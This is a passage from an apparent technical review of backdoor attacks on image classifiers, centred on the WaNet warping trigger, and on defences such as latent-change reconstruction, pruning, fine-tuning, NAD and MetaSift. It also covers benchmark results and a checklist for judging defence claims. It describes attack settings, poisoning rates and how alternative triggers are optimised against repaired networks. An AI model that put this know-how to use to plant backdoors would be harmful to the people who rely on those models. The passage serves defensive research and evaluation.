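Here $w_k$ contains the last layer's weights for class $k$. The constraint requires class $k$ to score at least as high as every rival $j$ on every image $i$ (the formula leaves out the layer's bias terms). Only the most resistant image matters for each rival, so ten classes give nine constraints, however many images there are. The problem is also convex, so a solver can find the best possible solution.

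For example, suppose there are two classes and two activations, with $w_k-w_j=(3,4)$, and class $j$ scores 20 higher than class $k$ on the most resistant image. Then $s_k$ must satisfy $(3,4)\cdot s_k\ge20$. The shortest such vector is $(2.4, 3.2)$, which has length 4. If a backdoor had brought the boundary closer, so that class $j$ led by at most 5 on any image, the shortest vector would have length 1.

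The defender compares the vector lengths for all the classes and treats a class with an unusually short vector as the likely target label. The table shows how many standard deviations the shortest length is below the mean.

| Dataset | WaNet, target class | WaNet, next class | Clean model, lowest class | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.91 | 0.14 | 1.48 | 2.0 |
| GTSRB | 3.88 | 1.27 | 1.52 | 2.0 |
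| Tiny ImageNet | 6.43 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 3.5 |

WaNet stands out clearly. On CIFAR-10, its value of 2.91 is close to three, the maximum possible with ten classes. The thresholds are less convincing, because they differ between datasets and each dataset has only one clean model. The CIFAR-10 threshold would have flagged the clean Tiny ImageNet model.

The last step is to fine-tune the network on

$$\frac1N\sum_i\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(g(h_i+s_t),y_i\big)\Big],$$

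where $g$ is the last layer and $t$ is the suspected target label. The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second trains the network to return the correct label even after the simulated effect of the trigger.

### Results on WaNet

Iwahana and colleagues compared their method with eight others, giving each defender 5% of the training data. Four of the eight have not been described yet: CLP, RNP, TSBD and FST. CLP removes channels whose output can change unusually sharply with their input, and needs no images. RNP and TSBD both make the network unlearn clean images and use its response to identify backdoor neurons. FST fine-tunes the network while pushing its features away from those the backdoor used. Each table cell shows clean accuracy and then ASR, both in percent, for WaNet on an 18-layer residual network.

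| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.41 / 99.59 | 93.99 / 97.07 | 62.37 / 99.58 |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.35 / 0.79 | 95.76 / 10.79 | 58.80 / 0.17 |
| CLP | 10.23 / 100.00 | 20.59 / 100.00 | 48.17 / 0.63 |
| ANP | 92.73 / 1.48 | 84.39 / 0.00 | 36.74 / 99.05 |
| RNP | 93.40 / 87.78 | 87.75 / 0.00 | 36.42 / 51.66 |
| TSBD | 88.14 / 83.56 | 91.82 / 94.20 | 50.41 / 99.88 |
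| FT-SAM | 92.57 / 1.28 | 95.36 / 0.01 | 55.18 / 0.39 |
| SAU | 91.48 / 1.57 | 95.04 / 0.03 | 57.43 / 3.90 |
| FST | 93.33 / 2.23 | 89.81 / 0.01 | 53.89 / 0.12 |
| Latent-change reconstruction | 92.39 / 0.52 | 95.60 / 0.00 | 61.37 / 0.02 |

The methods that only prune (CLP, ANP and RNP) give inconsistent results. After CLP, the CIFAR-10 network gave the target label to every warped image and classified only 10.23% of clean images correctly, about the same accuracy as labelling every image "airplane". Removing the wrong channels seems to have caused the same collapse that amplifying the network's weights can cause.

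All the fine-tuning methods except TSBD worked, although Fine-Pruning left an attack success rate of 10.79% on GTSRB. The TSBD result may be unfair, because Iwahana and colleagues replaced the method's fine-tuning procedure, which lowered accuracy too much, with a standard one.

Their own method has the lowest or joint lowest ASR on every dataset, but the margins are small against WaNet. Its clearest advantage is clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which is 2.6 percentage points higher than the next best. Differences of a few points could be chance, though, because clean accuracy on that dataset fell to 56.87% when they doubled the clean data to 10%, even though more data should help.

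They also write that their method outperforms all others in both clean accuracy and ASR on a larger, 50-layer network. Their table doesn't support this for WaNet, where Fine-Pruning had a clean accuracy of 91.99% and an ASR of 0.90%, compared with 90.05% and 0.69% for the new method. The new method is more consistent across attacks, since Fine-Pruning left BadNets at 58.88% on that network, but a defender worried only about warping attacks might do just as well with Fine-Pruning, which dates from 2018.

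The amount of clean data affects accuracy more than ASR. With 1% of the training set, the new method reduced WaNet's ASR to 0.19% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on the other two datasets, but clean accuracy on GTSRB fell from 93.99% to 80.58%. One per cent of GTSRB is about 390 images, or nine for each type of sign, and a customer who downloaded the model may not have that many.

Tuning is another difficulty. Iwahana and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, 2.0 and 0.1 on the three datasets after looking at how clean accuracy and ASR changed, but a real defender can't measure ASR without the trigger. The method also assumes that one class stands out, so it isn't suited to an all-to-all backdoor, in which every class is a target.

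### Can other triggers still work after a repair?

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* argues that a repair can disable the attacker's trigger but leave the backdoor in place. On this view, training with a trigger creates a region of latent space that the model assigns to the target label, and many different changes to an image, which the paper calls alternative triggers, can move it into that region.

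To find them, it first computes the average direction in which the original trigger moves the latent representation $h(x)$:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert},$$

where the two $\mu$ are the mean representations of triggered and clean images. It then adjusts the pixels of each image, step by step, to increase

$$-\ell\big(f(x),t\big)+\beta\,h(x)^\top d.$$

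The first term favours the target label $t$, and the second favours movement in the trigger's direction. A limit on the change to each pixel, between 8 and 32 steps on the 256-step scale, keeps the image recognisable.

In the experiments on WaNet, these optimised perturbations forced the target label on 100% of images in the unrepaired CIFAR-10 network, compared with 60.29% for the warp itself. The table shows the results after two repairs. BAN, described earlier as a detector, can also repair a network by fine-tuning it while applying the weight changes that do the most damage.

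| Repair | ASR of the original warp | ASR of alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BAN, 5% clean data | 8.58% | 81.96% |
| NAD, clean teacher | 10.37% | 68.06% |

Both repairs appear complete when tested with the original warp, but an attacker with access to the repaired network could still get the target label for most images. The paper also tested the best case for a defender, in which the defender knows the original trigger and fine-tunes the network on triggered images with correct labels. This reduced the original warp's attack success rate to close to chance, but the alternative triggers often still worked.

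These results don't show that the *backdoor* survived, because this kind of search also works on clean networks. With full access to the weights, changing each image separately can usually force almost any label. In the paper's own baseline, a standard adversarial attack that didn't use the direction $d$ reached WaNet's target label on 99.07% of CIFAR-10 images without changing any pixel by more than 8 steps. Attributing the results to the backdoor would require running the same search on a clean network or aiming it at labels the attacker never chose, and the paper reports neither test.

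Measuring movement along $d$ does not fill the gap, because the search rewards such movement and so should be expected to produce it. In one place, the paper also defines the backdoor region as every representation that the last layer assigns to the target label. By that definition, the region also includes a photograph of a real airplane and any adversarial example that a clean network labels "airplane".

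Alternative triggers worked on every image before the repair and on 68–82% afterwards, so the repaired networks were somewhat harder to attack. These triggers are also less convenient for the attacker. WaNet uses one warping field for all images and needs no further access to the network, whereas the alternative triggers require a separate optimisation for each image. They are probably also easier to see. On CIFAR-10, their average LPIPS score was about 0.127, compared with 0.007 for the warp, although the score hardly changed when the pixel limit quadrupled, which makes the measurement a little suspect.

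An experiment by Iwahana and colleagues is better evidence that a repair can leave a backdoor dormant. They pruned the neurons that their method had identified, which cut the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 37.74%. When they then fine-tuned the network on clean images, the ASR returned to 100%. WaNet's ASR instead fell further, from 36.99% after pruning to 20.22% after fine-tuning. Still, anyone who adapts a repaired network to a new task would be wise to test it again.

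The argument about alternative triggers is therefore right about how to measure removal, although its experiments don't settle whether the backdoor survives. A low ASR for the original warp shows only that this warp no longer works, and the target label may still be easier to reach than the others. A defender could check this more directly by recalculating the shortest vectors $s_k$ after the repair. If the target's vector is still much shorter than the rest, part of the backdoor remains. Iwahana and colleagues report these lengths only for unrepaired networks.

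### Does the correct label come back?

As with defences during training, a low ASR after a repair doesn't guarantee that the network classifies images correctly. In the most extreme case, ANP reduced WaNet's ASR to 0.00% on the 50-layer network, but clean accuracy fell from 92.83% to 12.36%. The network stopped giving the target label because it had lost most of its ability to classify images.

Clean accuracy reveals a failure of that size, but not one that affects only warped images. Robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their original labels, would reveal that kind of failure, but Iwahana and colleagues don't report it. They combine the changes in clean accuracy and ASR into a single score. The ruined ANP network scores 60.48%, higher than the 50% for a network that a repair leaves unchanged.

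The repairs differ in how directly they train the network to label triggered images correctly. I-BAU trains it to give perturbed images their true labels, and latent-change reconstruction does the same for shifted representations, so both should restore the correct labels of warped images if their simulated changes resemble those the warp causes. SAU requires only that the repaired network's label differ from the backdoored network's. Fine-Pruning, NAD, ANP and FT-SAM never show the network anything like a triggered image, so they depend on it labelling such images correctly once the backdoor is gone.

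A patch can cover part of an object, but WaNet's warped images are almost identical to the originals, so a network without a backdoor should classify them nearly as well. After a successful repair, robust accuracy should probably be within one or two percentage points of clean accuracy. A larger gap would suggest that the warp still has some effect.

Liu and colleagues used a measure of this kind in 2018 for their traffic-sign attack, which aimed at any wrong label and not at one in particular. They defined success as

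$$1-\frac{A_{\text{trig}}}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $A_{\text{trig}}$ is the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is its clean accuracy. Suppose a repaired network classifies 92% of clean images correctly, gives the target label to 1% of warped ones and the correct label to 69% of them. Its ASR is 1%, but on Liu and colleagues' measure the attack still succeeds 25% of the time.

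## Why do published results on the same attack disagree?

Papers that test "WaNet" often test different attacks under that name. On CIFAR-10, with no defence and the same poisoning rate, the warp succeeded on 99.55% of images in Nguyen and Tran's experiment but on only 60.29% in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. On CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer residual network, Zhu and colleagues report 94.29%, but Abad and colleagues report 47.87%. These gaps can come from the warp's settings, who controls the training, the network, or how the results are averaged. The same choices also affect which defences seem to work.

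### Fixed or changing training images

Nguyen and Tran's code makes a new choice of which images to warp in each batch, so the network can be trained on the same image of a ship both unwarped with its correct label and warped with the label "airplane". The two versions of the image differ only in the warp, which should make the warp easy to learn.

In a poison-only attack, the attacker has to choose the altered images in advance. In their poison-only version for CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues kept the original grid size, strength and noise rate, and inserted triggers before the random crops and flips. Flipping a warped image mirrors its warping field, so the network has to learn two versions of the trigger. These conditions did little to weaken the attack, which still succeeded 98.64% of the time at half the original poisoning rate.

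The two main toolkits, BackdoorBox and BackdoorBench, differ on this point, so if a paper mentions only a toolkit's default WaNet, readers must look up which attack the paper used.

### A rougher warp for larger images

The original settings failed when Huang and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet. They used 30 classes, 224 × 224 pixel images and a 5% poisoning rate, and searched for settings that worked. The table shows the effect of grid size $k$ at strength $s = 1$, with noise mode off.

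| Grid size $k$ | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78.31 | 6.87 |
| 32 | 77.64 | 14.98 |
| 128 | 81.29 | 91.69 |
| 224 | 80.98 | 96.22 |

The warping strength $s$ mattered less. With $k = 224$, reducing $s$ from 1 to 0.4 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 80.06%. The main experiments used $k = 224$ and $s = 1$.

This is hardly the same trigger, because a 224 by 224 grid on an image of that size makes every pixel its own control point. Nothing is interpolated, so the field is no longer smooth. If the code measures offsets as the original does, each pixel's sampling point moves independently, by about half a pixel on average and at most one pixel. Neighbouring sampling points can even swap order. For example, if the point for pixel 10 moves 0.8 pixels to the right and the point for pixel 11 moves 0.8 to the left, they end up at 10.8 and 10.2. Straight edges become ragged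 instead of bending. The result is closer to Flareon's field, or to the jitter in noise mode, than to the original smooth warp.

The rough field may work better on large photographs because ImageNet training usually crops and rescales each image at random. This cropping and rescaling changes the image far more than a smooth half-pixel bend does, but the network could probably still detect the ragged edges left by a rough field.

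Turning noise mode on reduced the attack success rate from 96.22% to 31.72%. On CIFAR-10, the network can distinguish triggered images from noise images by the smoothness of the warp. Here both kinds of image have rough warps, so the network had to recognise the particular warping field, and it mostly failed. This suggests that the network trained without noise mode was responding to ragged edges in general. If so, many other rough fields would also activate the backdoor.

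The rough version is probably also easier to see. Nguyen and Tran judged the warp almost invisible up to a certain grid size and strength, and the rough version exceeds both limits. Their user study tested only the smooth version.

Defences also perform differently against the two versions. Huang and colleagues used the rough warp without noise mode on the VGGFace2 faces too. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

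| Defence | CIFAR-10, smooth warp, noise mode on | ImageNet, rough warp, noise mode off | VGGFace2, rough warp, noise mode off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.29 / 98.64 | 80.98 / 96.22 | 91.41 / 98.75 |
| ShrinkPad | 74.76 / 85.59 | 63.74 / 3.58 | 78.62 / 30.13 |
| Neural Cleanse, then retraining | 92.44 / 98.52 | 80.32 / 99.32 | 91.32 / 95.09 |

ShrinkPad, which here shrank each image by 10% and padded it back to size, looks useless on CIFAR-10 and excellent on ImageNet. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, which should partly cancel offsets that differ from pixel to pixel but barely affect a smooth bend. A reader who saw only the ImageNet column might conclude that resizing defeats WaNet. (It also cost between 12 and 20 percentage points of clean accuracy, so it is a poor defence in any case.)

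More surprisingly, leaving out noise mode exposed the smooth warp to Neural Cleanse in Nguyen and Tran's tests, but did not help the defence against the rough warp. One reason may be that Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that alters only a few pixels, which cannot closely imitate ragged edges all over a large image. The defence also left an ordinary BadNets patch with an ASR of 32.22% on ImageNet, so it may struggle with large images whatever the trigger.

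The low attack success rates for decoupling-based training on ImageNet and VGGFace2 were also measured with the rough warp. The defence was tested against the warp that Nguyen and Tran designed only on CIFAR-10.

### One benchmark, many combinations

BackdoorBench runs attacks and defences in the same code to make their results comparable. In the 2024 edition, Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet), with four network designs and poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. They report 11,492 evaluations, about three-quarters of the 15,360 possible combinations. They class WaNet as a training-controlled attack with an invisible, global trigger (one that covers the whole image).

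On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that poisoning more images usually raised the attack success rate (ASR) when there was no defence or when the defence tried to filter out poisoned images, as spectral signatures does. With fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, neural attention distillation (NAD) and Neural Cleanse, the ASR after the defence tended to rise with the poisoning rate and then fall. In their example, a network backdoored at a 5% poisoning rate already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. At 10%, the network classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning altered its neurons much more.

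How well anti-backdoor learning detects poisoned images can change abruptly with the poisoning rate. Against one clean-label attack, none of the 500 images it set aside as suspicious were poisoned at a 5% poisoning rate, but all 500 were at 10%. WaNet papers mostly use one of these two rates, so two groups could test the same defence carefully and reach opposite conclusions.

Results also depend on the network. At a 1% poisoning rate, WaNet and two other attacks with image-dependent triggers generally did worse on VGG-19 than on the other designs. VGG-19 is an older design that lacks the shortcut connections of residual networks. Wu and colleagues also found that WaNet's ASR was high only above a certain grid size, which agrees with the ImageNet table above.

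Their WaNet network was also unusual because its loss on clean images increased very steeply when its weights changed, whereas this loss was fairly flat for most attacks. That fits the success against WaNet of detectors that disturb a model's weights, such as IBD-PSC. A poison-only version might not be as sensitive to weight changes, so it would be worth running those detectors on both versions.

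BackdoorBench also provides some evidence on whether defences restore correct labels. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, ASR and robust accuracy added up to nearly 100% for most pairs of attack and defence, so images that lost the target label usually got their correct one back. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the sum was well below 100% for most pairs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes. But an unattacked network of this type classified only 71% of clean images correctly on CIFAR-100 and 58% on Tiny ImageNet, so even a perfect repair could not have brought the sum close to 100%.

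### Rerunning the defences on ImageNet-1K

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers and reran 16 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet-1K. They used five attacks, four networks and poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, plus runs with no poisoning. The 2,798 successful runs they counted took more than 170 days of computing. The next table shows WaNet's results before any defence was applied, in percent, with BadNets for comparison.

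| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, WaNet | ASR, WaNet | ASR, BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DenseNet-121 | 99.14 | 76.78 | 99.92 | 99.99 |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 98.90 | 98.84 | 56.41 | 99.91 |
| MNIST | VGG-19 | 98.96 | 97.76 | 99.33 | 99.98 |
| MNIST | ViT-B/16 | 98.06 | 97.72 | 54.36 | 99.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 79.09 | 68.96 | 45.29 | 99.33 |
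| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 76.87 | 67.05 | 47.87 | 97.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | 72.44 | 51.65 | 34.15 | 98.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 91.09 | 90.56 | 45.50 | 98.93 |
| ImageNet-1K | DenseNet-121 | 69.57 | 69.07 | 68.14 | 79.82 |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-18 | 57.72 | 63.77 | 49.01 | 79.66 |
| ImageNet-1K | VGG-19 | 67.70 | 67.62 | 49.11 | 83.28 |
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 | 82.41 | 82.12 | 47.91 | 79.85 |

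WaNet's mediocre figures here appear to be averages over the four poisoning rates. An ASR near 50% may therefore mean that the warp failed at low rates and worked almost perfectly at high ones. Success rates of 2%, 5%, 90% and 98%, for example, would average 49%. If so, Zhu and colleagues' 94.29% at a 10% poisoning rate would not contradict these results. Some of these networks would also have made a customer suspicious. WaNet lowered DenseNet-121's clean accuracy by more than 22 points on MNIST, a dataset on which nearly any network gets 98%.

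On MNIST, NAD and PDB (which has the defender plant a harmless backdoor during training) reduced ASR to between 10% and 18% for BadNets, the blended trigger and WaNet alike, and kept clean accuracy at 92–99%. These results are better than they look, because Abad and colleagues seem to include images of the target class when measuring ASR, which makes about 10% the lowest ASR to expect on ten digits.

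Most defences failed on ImageNet-1K. Several, including NAD, I-BAU and anti-backdoor learning, left clean accuracy near zero. PDB did not finish within ten hours.

The ASRs of the ruined networks are a poor measure of how well the triggers worked. A network that gives every ImageNet image the same label is right for one image in 1,000, or 0.1%, which was the average clean accuracy after NAD. Its ASR is 100% if that label is the target and zero otherwise. NAD's average ASR was 50.0% at four of the five poisoning rates, including the one with no poisoned images, and 42.9%, or three-sevenths, at the other. These averages probably reflect how many networks gave every image the target label.

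### The one defence that scaled

MetaSift, a 2023 method, was the only defence that worked against all three triggers on ImageNet-1K. It kept clean accuracy at about 71% and ASR at 0.7% or lower for BadNets, the blended trigger and WaNet. (For WaNet alone there was a second exception: BadExpert, which extracts the backdoor's behaviour from a model and uses it to recognise triggered inputs, failed on the other two triggers but not on the warp.)

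MetaSift searches a suspect dataset for a clean subset to train on. A network trained only on clean images will classify a warped ship as a ship, so the false label "airplane" produces a high loss. Because nobody knows at the start which images are clean, the method roughly alternates between training a network on the images currently rated as likely to be clean and lowering the rating of those the network gets wrong.

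On CIFAR-100, the same defence reduced clean accuracy to between 9% and 13%, even when no images were poisoned. At a 20% poisoning rate, the average attack success rate was still 68.3%. This failure is odd because the defence succeeded on the hardest dataset, and CIFAR-100 is easier.

Pre-trained weights might explain the disagreement. A vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 is hard to train from scratch to 91% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so at least that network had probably been trained on other images first. If the ImageNet networks also started with weights already trained on ImageNet, then one that got too few images to learn the backdoor would still have kept its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a network that got too few images could not have learned the classes. This is speculation, but if it is right, MetaSift's ImageNet result would be weaker evidence about training a network from scratch on a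 poisoned dataset.

### Default settings and tuned settings

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its official code. They call this the only fair and realistic choice, but acknowledge that it probably underestimates several methods. Huang and colleagues instead tuned NAD for each attack, searching for the settings that gave the best balance of clean accuracy and ASR. Against WaNet, the imitation strength $\beta$ they selected was 1,000 on CIFAR-10, 9,000 on ImageNet and 30 on VGGFace2, so no single default could suit all three.

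Plain fine-tuning is just as sensitive. For the first stage of NAD, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored networks on 5% of the clean training data at three learning rates, which control how far each step moves the weights. The table shows clean accuracy, followed by ASR, for WaNet.

| Dataset | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.16 / 97.65 | 90.60 / 10.37 | 48.74 / 2.75 |
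| ImageNet, 30 classes | 80.63 / 99.39 | 79.11 / 67.09 | 59.11 / 0.34 |
| VGGFace2, 30 classes | 88.19 / 99.73 | 89.01 / 99.69 | 89.05 / 91.40 |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning mostly removes WaNet at a learning rate of 0.01 but not at 0.001. A defender without the trigger can only compare the two settings by clean accuracy, which would favour 0.001 and leave the backdoor in place. Tuned results therefore show what a method could achieve with information the defender lacks. Results with default settings may only reflect that the method was designed for a different dataset.

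### What to check in a claim to have defeated WaNet

- Which attack was it? The paper should state who trained the model, whether noise mode was on, the grid size, strength and image size, and the poisoning rate. A defence that stops only the rough warp, or only a warp without noise mode, has not been shown to stop the original.
- What was the ASR before the defence, on the same network? Lowering it from 48% to 5% is a smaller achievement than lowering it from 99%. The paper should also give clean accuracy before and after.
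- Which datasets and networks did the authors use? A result for residual networks on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to a vision transformer or to large photographs.
- How much clean data does the defence need? Five per cent of the training set is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10 but more than 50,000 for ImageNet-1K.
- What does it do to a model without a backdoor? In Abad and colleagues' runs with no poisoning on CIFAR-100, average clean accuracy was 39.6% after I-BAU and 68.3% after NAD, compared with about 80% for undefended networks. For a detector, the equivalent figure is how many clean models or images it flags. Most of the papers in the review don't discuss the effect on clean models.
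- Did the authors repeat the experiment? When Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was mostly stable, but ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences. Their own tables contain a warning too: the ResNet-18 trained on clean ImageNet was six points less accurate than the one trained with WaNet, which is more likely to reflect a poor run than a benefit of poisoning.
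- Did they test an attacker who knows about the defence? About 58% of the 183 papers did so in some form. For a warp, the useful test is one in which the attacker can change the field, its strength and the noise images in response. An adaptive patch or additive pattern is weaker evidence.
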